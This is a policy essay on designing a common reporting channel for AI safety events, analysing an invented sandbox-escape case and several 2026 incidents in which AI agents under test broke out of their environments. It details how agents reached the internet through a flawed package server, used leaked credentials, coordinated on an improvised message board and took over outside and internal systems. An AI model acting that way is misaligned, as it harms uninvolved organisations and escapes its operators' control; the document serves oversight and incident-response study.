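# A common real-time reporting standard for AI safety events: can it be specified without prescribing how it is built?

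## What is AI safety telemetry, and what would a common channel consist of?

Telemetry is data that a running system automatically records and sends about its own operation. Aircraft, power stations, web servers and AI systems all produce it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other computers. When a company runs one, the software around the model can record each command and network connection, along with its time. AI safety telemetry is the part of this data that is relevant to whether the system did something dangerous.

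Developers collect safety telemetry with their own software and detectors, and there is no common standard for passing the resulting warnings quickly between organisations. A channel is an agreed route for sending a report from a sender to a recipient, with a set message format and time limit. With a universal channel, every developer would report in the same way but keep its own detectors and software.

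### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Much of the vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, so hazards include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, uses the same definitions in its specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI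 Incident Reporting* (2026), though the specification's list of terms has no entry for "near miss".

The OECD clarifies that harm can arise while a company is still developing a system, before any release, and that financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property.

These definitions depend on harm, but a developer will often know what an agent did well before anyone knows whether it hurt somebody. It is therefore useful to have a wider term, "safety event", for an occurrence in an AI system's operation that a standard or law marks as relevant to safety, whether or not harm followed. The US government recently defined one class of safety event, the "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal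 cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the present administration's name for AI.) In an SI control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set, even if no harm results.

### An invented case

Suppose that a developer, Northgate, tests an agent overnight on a software-repair task. The test environment should let the agent reach only a short list of network addresses. At 02:14 the agent finds a misconfigured proxy and opens a connection to the public internet. The harness, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools, writes the first relevant log entry, which records the time, the command and an address that is not on the list. At 02:16 the agent uses a password from a public code repository to log in to a server of Harrow Freight, a haulage company with no part in the test. By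 02:19 it has copied a file of customer addresses, and it then returns to its task.

At 09:30 a program that scans the night's logs flags the connection. At 11:05 an engineer confirms that the server is real and belongs to an outside company, and she stops the remaining runs. Northgate's alert reaches Harrow Freight at 12:10, and its notification reaches a public authority at 16:00.

The alert's latency, the time between the event and the alert's arrival at the recipient, is 9 hours and 54 minutes, counted from the login. Detection delay accounts for the first 7 hours and 14 minutes, until Northgate's own software detected something. The other 2 hours and 40 minutes are notification delay, the only part a common channel directly affects.

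The case is invented but plausible. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which the practice copy of a government form failed to load, and an Anthropic model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it.

The right term for the Northgate event depends on how far the agent got and whose definitions one uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and reserves "hazard" for a condition of the system, such as the badly configured proxy. The US guidance has its own near-miss category, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A plain reading of each scheme classifies three versions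 of the night as follows.

| What the agent did | Perset and Aranda | Wei and Heim | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to leave the test environment, but the controls held | AI hazard | Near miss | Control near-miss |
| Logged in to the outside server, but caused no harm | AI hazard | Near miss | Control incident |
| Copied the customer file | AI incident | Harm event | Control incident |

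The login in the middle row is the hardest to classify, because competent people could file it as a hazard, a near miss or an incident without making a mistake.

### Three meanings of "real-time"

People who call for real-time reporting of AI events may mean any of three flows of information, which differ in sender, recipient and speed.

A stream of records runs inside one company. At Northgate, the harness and network equipment send records to the company's monitoring software and security staff. Real-time here means seconds or less. Speed matters because agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, as participants told a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Standards already apply to this stream without specifying its software. For example, one provision that ETSI reproduces requires system operators to log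 system and user actions but does not name a logging product. Reports sent outside the company depend on such records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, interprets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as acknowledging that nobody can reconstruct an incident from hindsight alone.

An urgent alert goes from the developer to the organisation its system has affected. Harrow Freight needs it to cancel the stolen password and inspect the server, so a delay of minutes or hours matters. Harrow's logs record a login at 02:16 but don't indicate that an AI agent was behind it, while Northgate's logs record the agent's commands but not everything that changed on Harrow's machine. The alert may also have to go the other way, if Harrow notices the login first and works out whose agent it was. The US agencies therefore recommend that developers set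 up channels for receiving reports.

The notification to a public authority is for oversight and for warning others. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, distinct from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam says that several countries have asked AI firms to share details immediately so that governments can understand events in real time. He presumably wants a short, early message from a company that has noticed something, rather than every log line from every test.

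The October guidance keeps the three flows separate, with one practice each for monitoring, coordinating with affected parties and notifying government. Other sources use "real-time" more loosely. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) says that the OECD's incident monitor identifies events "in real-time", meaning that software scans the news media.

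### The six parts of a channel

A common channel for alerts or notifications has six parts: a trigger, a data model, a vocabulary, a transport, a time limit and a duty on the recipient. A standard can either fix a part, so that all senders or recipients do the same thing, or leave it open, so that each company or country decides.

The trigger is the condition that obliges a sender to report. A fixed trigger might be that an agent has logged in to a system outside its test without the owner's permission. With an open trigger, Northgate would decide whether the night's events were worth reporting. The choice of trigger affects which events get reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the event fell below the state's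 reporting threshold. The sender also needs to be able to tell whether the condition holds. Under the US definition, an action counts as "uninstructed" only if no adversary prompted it, which excludes the actions of an agent that followed malicious text planted on a web page. At 09:30 Northgate knows about the login but cannot know whether an adversary prompted it.

The data model is the list of fields in the message, with the meaning and permitted values of each. If a standard fixes the data model, the recipient's software can sort and compare reports from many senders. Otherwise, the recipient gets reports in free-form prose. The OECD framework of Perset and colleagues has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a much shorter list: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment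 and the effects. Northgate could fill in the assignment, the boundary and the containment by noon. The effects would take longer, and Harrow Freight would have to report some of them.

Vocabulary is the set of shared definitions behind the values. Two companies can use the same form, with the same box for the type of event, but define that type differently, as the middle row of the table shows. If a standard leaves the vocabulary open, computers can read the reports, but the events in them can't be reliably counted.

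Transport is how the message travels, such as by web request, e-mail or telephone call. If the transport is fixed, the sender knows where to write and the recipient knows where to look. The Straits Times reports that the Australian government learned of one OpenAI breach through an e-mail to a public mailbox, which can happen when the transport is left open. The recipient also needs a way to check who is writing. A security officer at Harrow Freight who receives an unsolicited message saying that an AI has entered the company's server, with a link for details, has good reason to delete it. ETSI lists establishing trust between the parties and assuring the integrity of the exchange among the five basic activities of cybersecurity information exchange, an older field.

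A time limit needs a length and a starting point. If the limit is four hours, Northgate must know whether they began at 09:30, when the software flagged the connection, or at 11:05, when the engineer confirmed it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October that the company contacts an affected body immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but he named no deadline. He added that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know "as soon as we know". A standard can serve both groups if it lets the sender file an incomplete first report and complete it later, as the EU's AI Act does.

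The recipient must have a duty to acknowledge the report, act on it or pass it on. Without that duty, a channel may deliver reports promptly to an inbox that no one reads. The AI Act gives the national authority seven days from a notification to take appropriate measures. The OECD framework deliberately leaves the response to each country. Wei and Heim suggest that a recipient might share the information with others, disclose it publicly, audit the company or take regulatory action.

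### What exists, and what remains to be decided

By December 2026 parts of such a channel existed, but no universal real-time channel appeared to be in operation. ETSI has published a format for incident records, other standards are in draft, and several jurisdictions legally require reporting. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the White House's task force was still working on national standards for developers' incident reports in mid-November. The milestones that the government and six companies announced on 3 December, as listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), cover internal controls, auditors and board committees but not a common reporting channel.

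The central question is which of the six parts must be common for reports to be usable, and whether fixing those parts dictates the design of the AI system or its monitoring. A rule is implementation-neutral if it states what a developer must achieve or send, but not which software, detector or design to use. The transport, the time limit and the recipient's duty seem fairly easy to specify this way. Northgate could send the same message to the same address within four hours whatever kind of model it runs.

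The data model is more likely to dictate how a system is built. Participants in the NIST workshop made "reasoning-layer telemetry" a technical priority, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. This means records of activity in an AI system's reasoning that conventional security monitoring may not capture. If a standard made such a record mandatory, a developer whose model produced no readable reasoning would have to change the model or break the rule, and the reporting format would have become a design requirement. One way to avoid this is the record format described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which requires its agent-specific fields in every entry but marks a field as missing where support for it is lacking. However, this lets a developer with something to hide, or merely with poor logs, leave out a lot of information.

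The trigger is hard to specify because a developer can report only what it is able to notice. If a standard required Northgate to report whenever a named detector gave a high score, it would prescribe the detector. It could avoid this by requiring a report of any unauthorised entry into an outside system. But had Northgate kept no record of outgoing connections, its software would have had nothing to flag at 09:30, and the company would not have had to report anything. Under such a rule, the developer with the worst monitoring has the lightest duties. One remedy is a performance-based rule, which sets a result and leaves the means to the developer. For instance, it might require a developer to be able to detect a login to an outside server within an hour. That rule names no product or method, but it does constrain how Northgate monitors its agents. Before defining any fields, the people writing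 the standard would have to decide whether so loose a constraint already amounts to prescribing the implementation.

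## What would a common channel have changed in the AI incidents of 2026?

A rule that constrains how developers monitor their agents needs a good reason, and the one usually given for a common channel is speed. Faster reporting could let someone stop an agent sooner, warn the organisations it has reached, and tell other developers what to look for.

Fast alerts matter for containment because agents work quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents went from running code in a single server process at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several clusters of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. An alert that took a day to arrive would have come too late to prevent that. The victim also needs a warning because, like Harrow Freight in the invented case, it has to secure its own systems.

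Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July, three days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, that AI executives were demanding more detail and that neither company had given the exact dates of the attack. Without dates, other developers have little to search for when checking whether their own agents have done something similar. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, soon asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth.

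All three benefits depend on someone knowing that an event has happened. The table lists four incidents from 2026, with blank cells for unconfirmed dates.

| Incident | Event | Developer's detection | Private notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
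| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September (Australian government) |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | | | 30 July |
| Google's test breach | May | | | Around 19 September |

### Hugging Face: a fast notice that came too late

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It meant the models to work as agents in a sealed environment, where an internal server supplied any software packages they needed. The agents found flaws in the server, reached the internet through it and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board the agents had improvised inside the package server. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a specially built dataset made a Hugging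 Face server expose its internal settings, including passwords.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's reconstruction. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but said it did not know which model powered it.

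OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on accounts connected with the package server. The company informed Hugging Face on 20 July. Measured from the first leak of passwords, the detection delay was 8 days and 7 hours. The notification delay was less than 36 hours. A channel with a four-hour limit could have removed most of the notification delay, but by then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for almost six days, and Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials OpenAI warned it about.

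An earlier notice would still have saved Hugging Face some work. On 16 July the company was trying to establish whether the intruder had touched customer data, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies' announcements came five days apart. A later Fortune (2026) article describes the agents' target as a set of test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. If OpenAI had explained this earlier, the investigators would have known where to look first.

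Other organisations might have gained more from a common channel. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) says that its agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it will continue to notify service owners. Hugging Face's post gave those owners little reason to check their own systems.

### The warnings before the attack

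The calculation changes if the clock starts earlier. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave well before 11 July, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed when the technical report came out. Around 26 May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

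On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the package server, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and replaced it with a rebuilt one. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

If a standard had required a report whenever an agent took control of a system outside its test environment, OpenAI would have had to file one by 5 July, six days before Hugging Face lost anything. The report would have gone to a public authority, since there was no reason yet to warn Hugging Face. An official who read it might have asked why the tests were about to resume.

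It is less clear that OpenAI would have sent it. Staff who saw no need to stop the run on 27 June might have seen no need to report it either. OpenAI admits in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate at the time that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. It also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate.

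Software had raised alerts in those weeks and people had looked into them, so the failure was one of judgement. A reporting duty might have helped indirectly, because somebody would have had to write down what the agents had done and ask a senior colleague to approve the text. A common message format without that duty would not have had the same effect.

On 6 July, the day after responders found the compromise, OpenAI did tell JFrog, which makes the package server, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Software companies have an established practice of reporting flaws to the product's maker, so OpenAI knew whom to tell and roughly what to say. It had no equally settled practice for reporting that its own agents had found the flaw and used it to take over a server. This is modest evidence for a common channel, since the same company in the same week reported quickly where a route existed.

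### Medicare: 84 days

The Medicare case is a much clearer example of slow reporting. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. It found a way to make a server at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance system, carry out instructions sent through a public statistics page. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

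The agent gained access on 18 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, and the company e-mailed the agency on 10 September, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* being one of several reports of the gap. Detection delay accounts for at most 55 of the 84 days and notification delay for at least 29. (The figure of 84 mixes an American date with an Australian one. In Australia it was already the early morning of 19 June, so the true interval was just under 83 days. A standard that sets time limits should also fix the time zone.)

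OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This reason has some merit, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A first message with the server's address, the date and the method of entry would probably have been enough for the agency to start checking.

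A one-day limit running from 12 August would have brought the warning forward by four weeks, but it would not have affected the preceding eight weeks, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct the further delay after the e-mail arrived. The e-mail reached an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff found it 35 and a half hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox. Analysts from Services Australia's round-the-clock security operations centre joined the investigation only on 14 September. Testers helped to confirm the flaw on the 15th, and the agency took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day, more than five and a half days after the e-mail arrived. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute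 heard about the breach on the 19th.

The transport and the recipient's duty would have mattered more here than the data model of a common channel. OpenAI's e-mail was reasonably informative, explaining that a model had run instructions on the server and what the model had read. But the company had no address to send it to that somebody watched at all hours. The agency also needed a quick way to tell that the message was genuine. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that the inbox was prone to hoaxes.

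The delay seems to have done limited damage. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or set up continuing access. Still, a flaw that let anyone run commands on a government server without a password stayed open for 88 days after the agent found it. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline around 18 August.

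Australia has since decided that notification should not be left to the company. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that such notices were at their discretion, and that both would welcome a legal requirement. The government has accepted a review that recommends mandatory reporting, but the review itself creates no duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

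### Anthropic and Google: totals without a division

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The first breach was in April, at least three months before the public disclosure. Google's breach happened in May, and the company confirmed it around 19 September, at least three and a half months later.

These intervals end with publication, so they may greatly overstate how long the affected organisations waited for a private warning. We also cannot split them into time before and after detection without knowing when each company first noticed the problem. A channel would have saved the organisations almost no time if Anthropic found its breaches in late July and told them the same day, but it could have saved them months if Anthropic found the breaches in April.

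The difference matters for judging any standard, and a data model could capture it by requiring two fields, one for when the developer first detected the event and one for when it told the affected party. Neither field requires a particular detector. A developer could still be vague about what counts as first detection. For the events around Hugging Face, OpenAI could have defended entering 27 June, 5 July or 19 July.

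One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A developer in that position may not know who owns the affected machines, a problem that the OpenAI cases do not raise. The developer's quickest useful alert would go to the people who run the library, who can at least remove the package. A channel that carried messages only to known victims would not have delivered that alert.

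### Can faster reporting speed up detection?

The two OpenAI timelines support a serious objection to a common reporting standard. Most of the delay at Hugging Face, and probably most of it in the Medicare case, came before OpenAI knew anything had happened. A reporting standard affects what happens after that point. On this view, governments that want to reduce the harm from rogue agents should focus on better monitoring.

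OpenAI's own experiments strengthen the objection. The company offers its customers a system in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier commands before they run, but it had not applied that system to the July tests. When OpenAI later tried it on a sample of the runs involved, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These results were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests. But if they hold up, the company could have cut its detection delay from eight days to perhaps minutes with software it already had, and no reporting format would have prompted it to use that software.

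The objection, however, depends on the developer being the one to detect the incident. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and held evidence that could identify the intruder. When the two companies shared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents had used to store their tools. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the connection emerged when OpenAI asked for help revoking some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack.

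Three days earlier, on 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Neither company made the connection from that exchange, even though each held half of the evidence.

A channel that also let victims query developers might have matched Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's records sooner. Suppose that on 14 July Hugging Face could have sent every large AI developer a short query listing the times of the attack and the server names and accounts involved, and that each developer had to search its records and answer within a day. If Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server, OpenAI could have learned of its role on 15 July instead of 20 July.

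Those five days could have helped OpenAI a good deal, though they would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which had already expelled the agents. On 19 July, agents in later test runs recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, took over machines in OpenAI's research network and read 956 stored secrets. If OpenAI had known on the 15th, it would have had time to stop the tests and remove the key.

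Such a query is also fairly easy to specify without prescribing how it is implemented. A developer must keep searchable records of its agents' outside connections, but it can store and search them however it likes. The drawback is that developers would carry out many searches that found nothing, because victims don't know whose agent they are dealing with and must write to every developer, and because many of the intrusions they ask about will turn out to be the work of human criminals.

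The victim must also notice the intrusion. Hugging Face did, but only after several of its security tools had produced signals that nobody connected during the attack. Services Australia appears to have learned of the intrusion into its systems from OpenAI's e-mail, so it had no query to send. In that case, a route from victims to developers would have made no difference in the first eight weeks.

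Shared alerts could also speed up detection by telling developers what to look for. The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to review past incidents across billions of agent runs, which is how it found the Medicare access. It documented that case about three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI needed no common channel to do this internally, but a short message to other companies that agents had used a package server to reach the internet would have given any developer with a similar server a reason to search its own records that week. There was probably something to find, since METR had documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

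OpenAI's current practice doesn't provide that kind of message quickly. The disclosure framework it published on 16 September puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware suggests this is why the Medicare breach was not among the six incidents OpenAI published that day. Publicity before the owner has fixed a flaw invites others to use it, which is a good reason for caution. But a confidential alert to other developers could have described how the agent got around the portal's blocks without naming the agency or the server, and OpenAI had enough information to start drafting one in August.

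## Do safety standards for other software prescribe methods or results?

If a reporting standard also covers detection, it may prescribe how developers build their monitoring. Regulators of aircraft, factories and cars faced a similar problem when companies began using software for tasks in which a fault could kill people. They could prescribe how companies write and test the software, or specify how well it must perform and leave the rest to the companies.

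### A scale from result to method

Few rules prescribe only methods or only results. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop at which officials and academics described a spectrum between the two. One example is a rule that railways must stop plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view. A tighter version requires plants to stay at least three feet from the track. Both leave the railway free to use mowers, herbicide or goats. An inspector can check the tighter rule with a tape measure, but a railway could obey it and still have a fire.

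DO-178C, the main guidance document for software in civil aircraft, sets objectives for software according to the worst effect its failure could have. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five categories of failure, from "catastrophic", which could mean several deaths and the loss of the aircraft, to "no effect" on safety. These categories correspond to software levels A to E. Level A software has the most objectives to satisfy and level E has none, according to *What is DO-178C*, a page from the engineering software company Ansys.

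The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) sets out how the guidance works. The guidance consists of objectives for the development process, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that a company has done so. A company that follows DO-178C must satisfy every objective for its software's level. A company may instead propose another way to show that it complies with the safety regulations, because the FAA calls the document "an acceptable means, but not the only means".

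DO-178C's objectives concern how a company develops and checks software, rather than how often the software fails in flight. For some objectives, someone who did not produce an item must verify it, which constrains how the company organises its work but leaves the choice of tools open. One of the FAA's own additions is closer to a results requirement. Software that staff can load onto installed equipment needs protection against corruption and partial loading, at a strength that suits the software's level, but the FAA does not prescribe a technique.

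IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as the controls that shut down a chemical process when the pressure rises too high. It gives each safety function an integrity level, and its tables list recommended techniques for each level. Omron, which makes control equipment, explains in *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* that a company can claim compliance without using any particular technique from the tables in the part on hardware and whole systems. But if the company leaves out a technique that is "highly recommended" for the function's integrity level, it has to explain why in writing.

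Assessors then judge the documents. The CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), a template for assessing compliance with the software part of IEC 61508, has columns beside each item for supporting documents and the assessor's comments.

Lists of techniques also become outdated. The University of Edinburgh lecture *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) warned that many of the methods in the standard's catalogue were out of date, and that later work had substantially revised or superseded every "formal method" on the list (formal methods use mathematics to prove properties of software). The lecture dated the catalogue's last revision to 2002. There is a later edition, IEC (2010), but it was also 14 years old by the time of the lecture.

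ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, also uses tables. A manufacturer assigns each hazard a level from A to D, based on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could keep control. LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, gives in-car entertainment as an example of level A and automatic braking as an example of level D in its *ISO 26262*.

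Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles* reproduces one of the standard's tables, on how thoroughly tests exercise the code. Take a piece of code that sounds an alarm if a door is open and the car is moving. Statement coverage needs only one test, in which the alarm sounds, because that test runs every instruction. Branch coverage also needs a test in which the alarm stays silent. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs three tests, to show that either closing the door or stopping the car is enough to silence the alarm. ISO 26262 recommends MC/DC at levels A to C and highly recommends it at level D. If the tests cover too little of the code, the manufacturer must add tests or give a rationale.

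The table below arranges these requirements from result to method.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | What the company can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Protect loadable software against corruption and partial loading | FAA guidance on DO-178C | Any protection strong enough for the software's level |
| Have someone who did not produce an item verify it | DO-178C, for some objectives | The person and the tools |
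| Use a highly recommended technique or justify leaving it out | IEC 61508 | Another technique, with a written reason |
| Test the code to the MC/DC measure (highly recommended at level D) | ISO 26262 | The individual tests and the software that counts them |

The option of giving a reason is important for neutrality. Coglianese and colleagues describe similar "equivalency clauses", which let a firm depart from a prescribed design if it shows that another performs as well. A standard for AI monitoring could likewise name good detectors without requiring any of them.

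These three standards mainly govern how companies develop software and assure others that it is safe, which they can do over months or years. They don't cover how one organisation should warn another within hours. Aviation, the car industry and nuclear power have separate live channels for that. DO-178C and its counterparts are therefore better models for deciding whether to trust a developer's monitoring than for designing the message itself.

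### Why regulators choose results, methods or plans

Standards for such dangerous software specify little about the final result, though a regulator could in principle set a maximum number of accidents per million hours and let manufacturers decide how to meet it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a theory of when such a limit makes sense.

On their account, a rule can target a company's output, its actions or its planning. The choice depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure the output and how similar the companies are. If measurement is cheap, the regulator should generally require a result. Each company can then look for the cheapest way to reach it or invent a better one, and the rule doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. If measurement is expensive but the companies do much the same thing with stable technology, the regulator can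 work out a good method once and require it everywhere.

Regulation is hardest when the regulator can't easily measure the output and the companies differ from one another. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation for such cases. Each company must analyse its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. The regulator checks the plan and, under many such rules, whether the company follows it.

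Meat inspectors in the United States traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production and the points where they can control them. For each point, the processor sets a limit, decides how and how often to take readings, and plans what to do when a reading goes past the limit. The processor also keeps records for the inspectors. The government publishes examples of hazards and responses, but the processor chooses its own limits and equipment.

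Rare disasters are also hard to measure because their risk can't be observed directly. An instrument can monitor a smokestack continuously, but regulators have to predict the risk of a nuclear accident from models. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise feared that companies would use such models for "legitimate self-delusion". The difficulty of measurement probably explains much of the emphasis on process and evidence in the software standards, because a regulator who relied on counting crashes to learn whether level A software was safe would have to wait for a disastrous number of them.

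The theory rests more on logic than on data. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing performance-based rules with other kinds and found none. Their search is more than twenty years old, and it shows only that nobody had tested governments' popular preference for performance-based rules at the time.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

A limit on car emissions is a performance-based rule. An instrument can measure the exhaust, and the manufacturer can choose whether to adjust the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or fit pollution controls. But regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, and a car's computer could detect whether the car was there or on the road, so a car could meet the limit during the test and exceed it in normal driving.

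In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed nearly 11 million vehicles to cheat on emissions tests, according to the economists Klier and Linn (2016). The software held emissions down during a test and let them rise afterwards. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review soon after the news broke, Coglianese wrote that the cars emitted up to 40 times what people had assumed from the legal limits. Volkswagen cheated because some of its diesel engines could not meet the limits without losing performance on the road, according to the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank.

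The law already banned "defeat devices" of this kind. Regulators took years to discover them, and did so only because a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

I think the problem was partly fraud, which can defeat any kind of rule. If regulators had prescribed a particular exhaust filter instead of a limit, Volkswagen could have fitted the filter and programmed the car to bypass it outside the laboratory. But companies can also shape their products to a test without such blatant cheating.

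Makers of heavy truck engines had a similar dispute with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 1990s. Their engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The EPA alleged that after some time on the road, the engines' computers changed the fuel mix to favour responsiveness over emissions control. The manufacturers denied installing defeat devices but agreed to pay $83 million. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash compare that sum, a record for the EPA at the time, with a $14.7 billion judgment against Volkswagen.

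Airbags are the more instructive case because the safety test fell short without anyone cheating. American regulators tested early airbags with crash dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed airbags that protected people of that size but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

A performance-based rule therefore needs a test that a company can't tailor its product to, or one that it can pass only by doing what the regulator wanted. Road tests come closer to the first kind because they measure the car in the setting that matters. Using crash-test dummies of several sizes helps with the second, since a manufacturer that designs for all of them has to protect most of the people who will sit in the car.

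### What an authority can measure

The arrival time of an AI event report meets this condition quite well. In the invented case, Northgate's notification arrived at 16:00 by the authority's own clock, and Northgate could not alter that reading. The authority's software could also check immediately whether the message contained every required field.

The measurement is weaker wherever it relies on the sender. If the time limit runs from detection, the sender can choose the later of two plausible starting points. It can also fill an awkward field with "under investigation", which is sometimes true. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, find the same weakness in rules that make AI companies disclose how their systems perform. A company may invent its results, or find ways to score well while doing less about the real problem.

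Detection is much harder to measure. The detection rate is the number of events caught divided by the number that happened, but an authority knows only how many the developer reported. A low count may be due to well-behaved agents or bad logs. If a developer reports ten events in a year, it may have caught every event that occurred, or a hundred may have occurred and it missed ninety.

Victims can provide a partial check, as Hugging Face did, much like the road tests in the Volkswagen case. But this evidence is more likely to reveal conspicuous intrusions, and it would have missed the Medicare case. An inspector could also plant test events, provided the developer's monitoring could not distinguish them from real ones. Car engineers similarly inject faults into software, a method that ISO 26262 highly recommends at level D, according to Rapita Systems.

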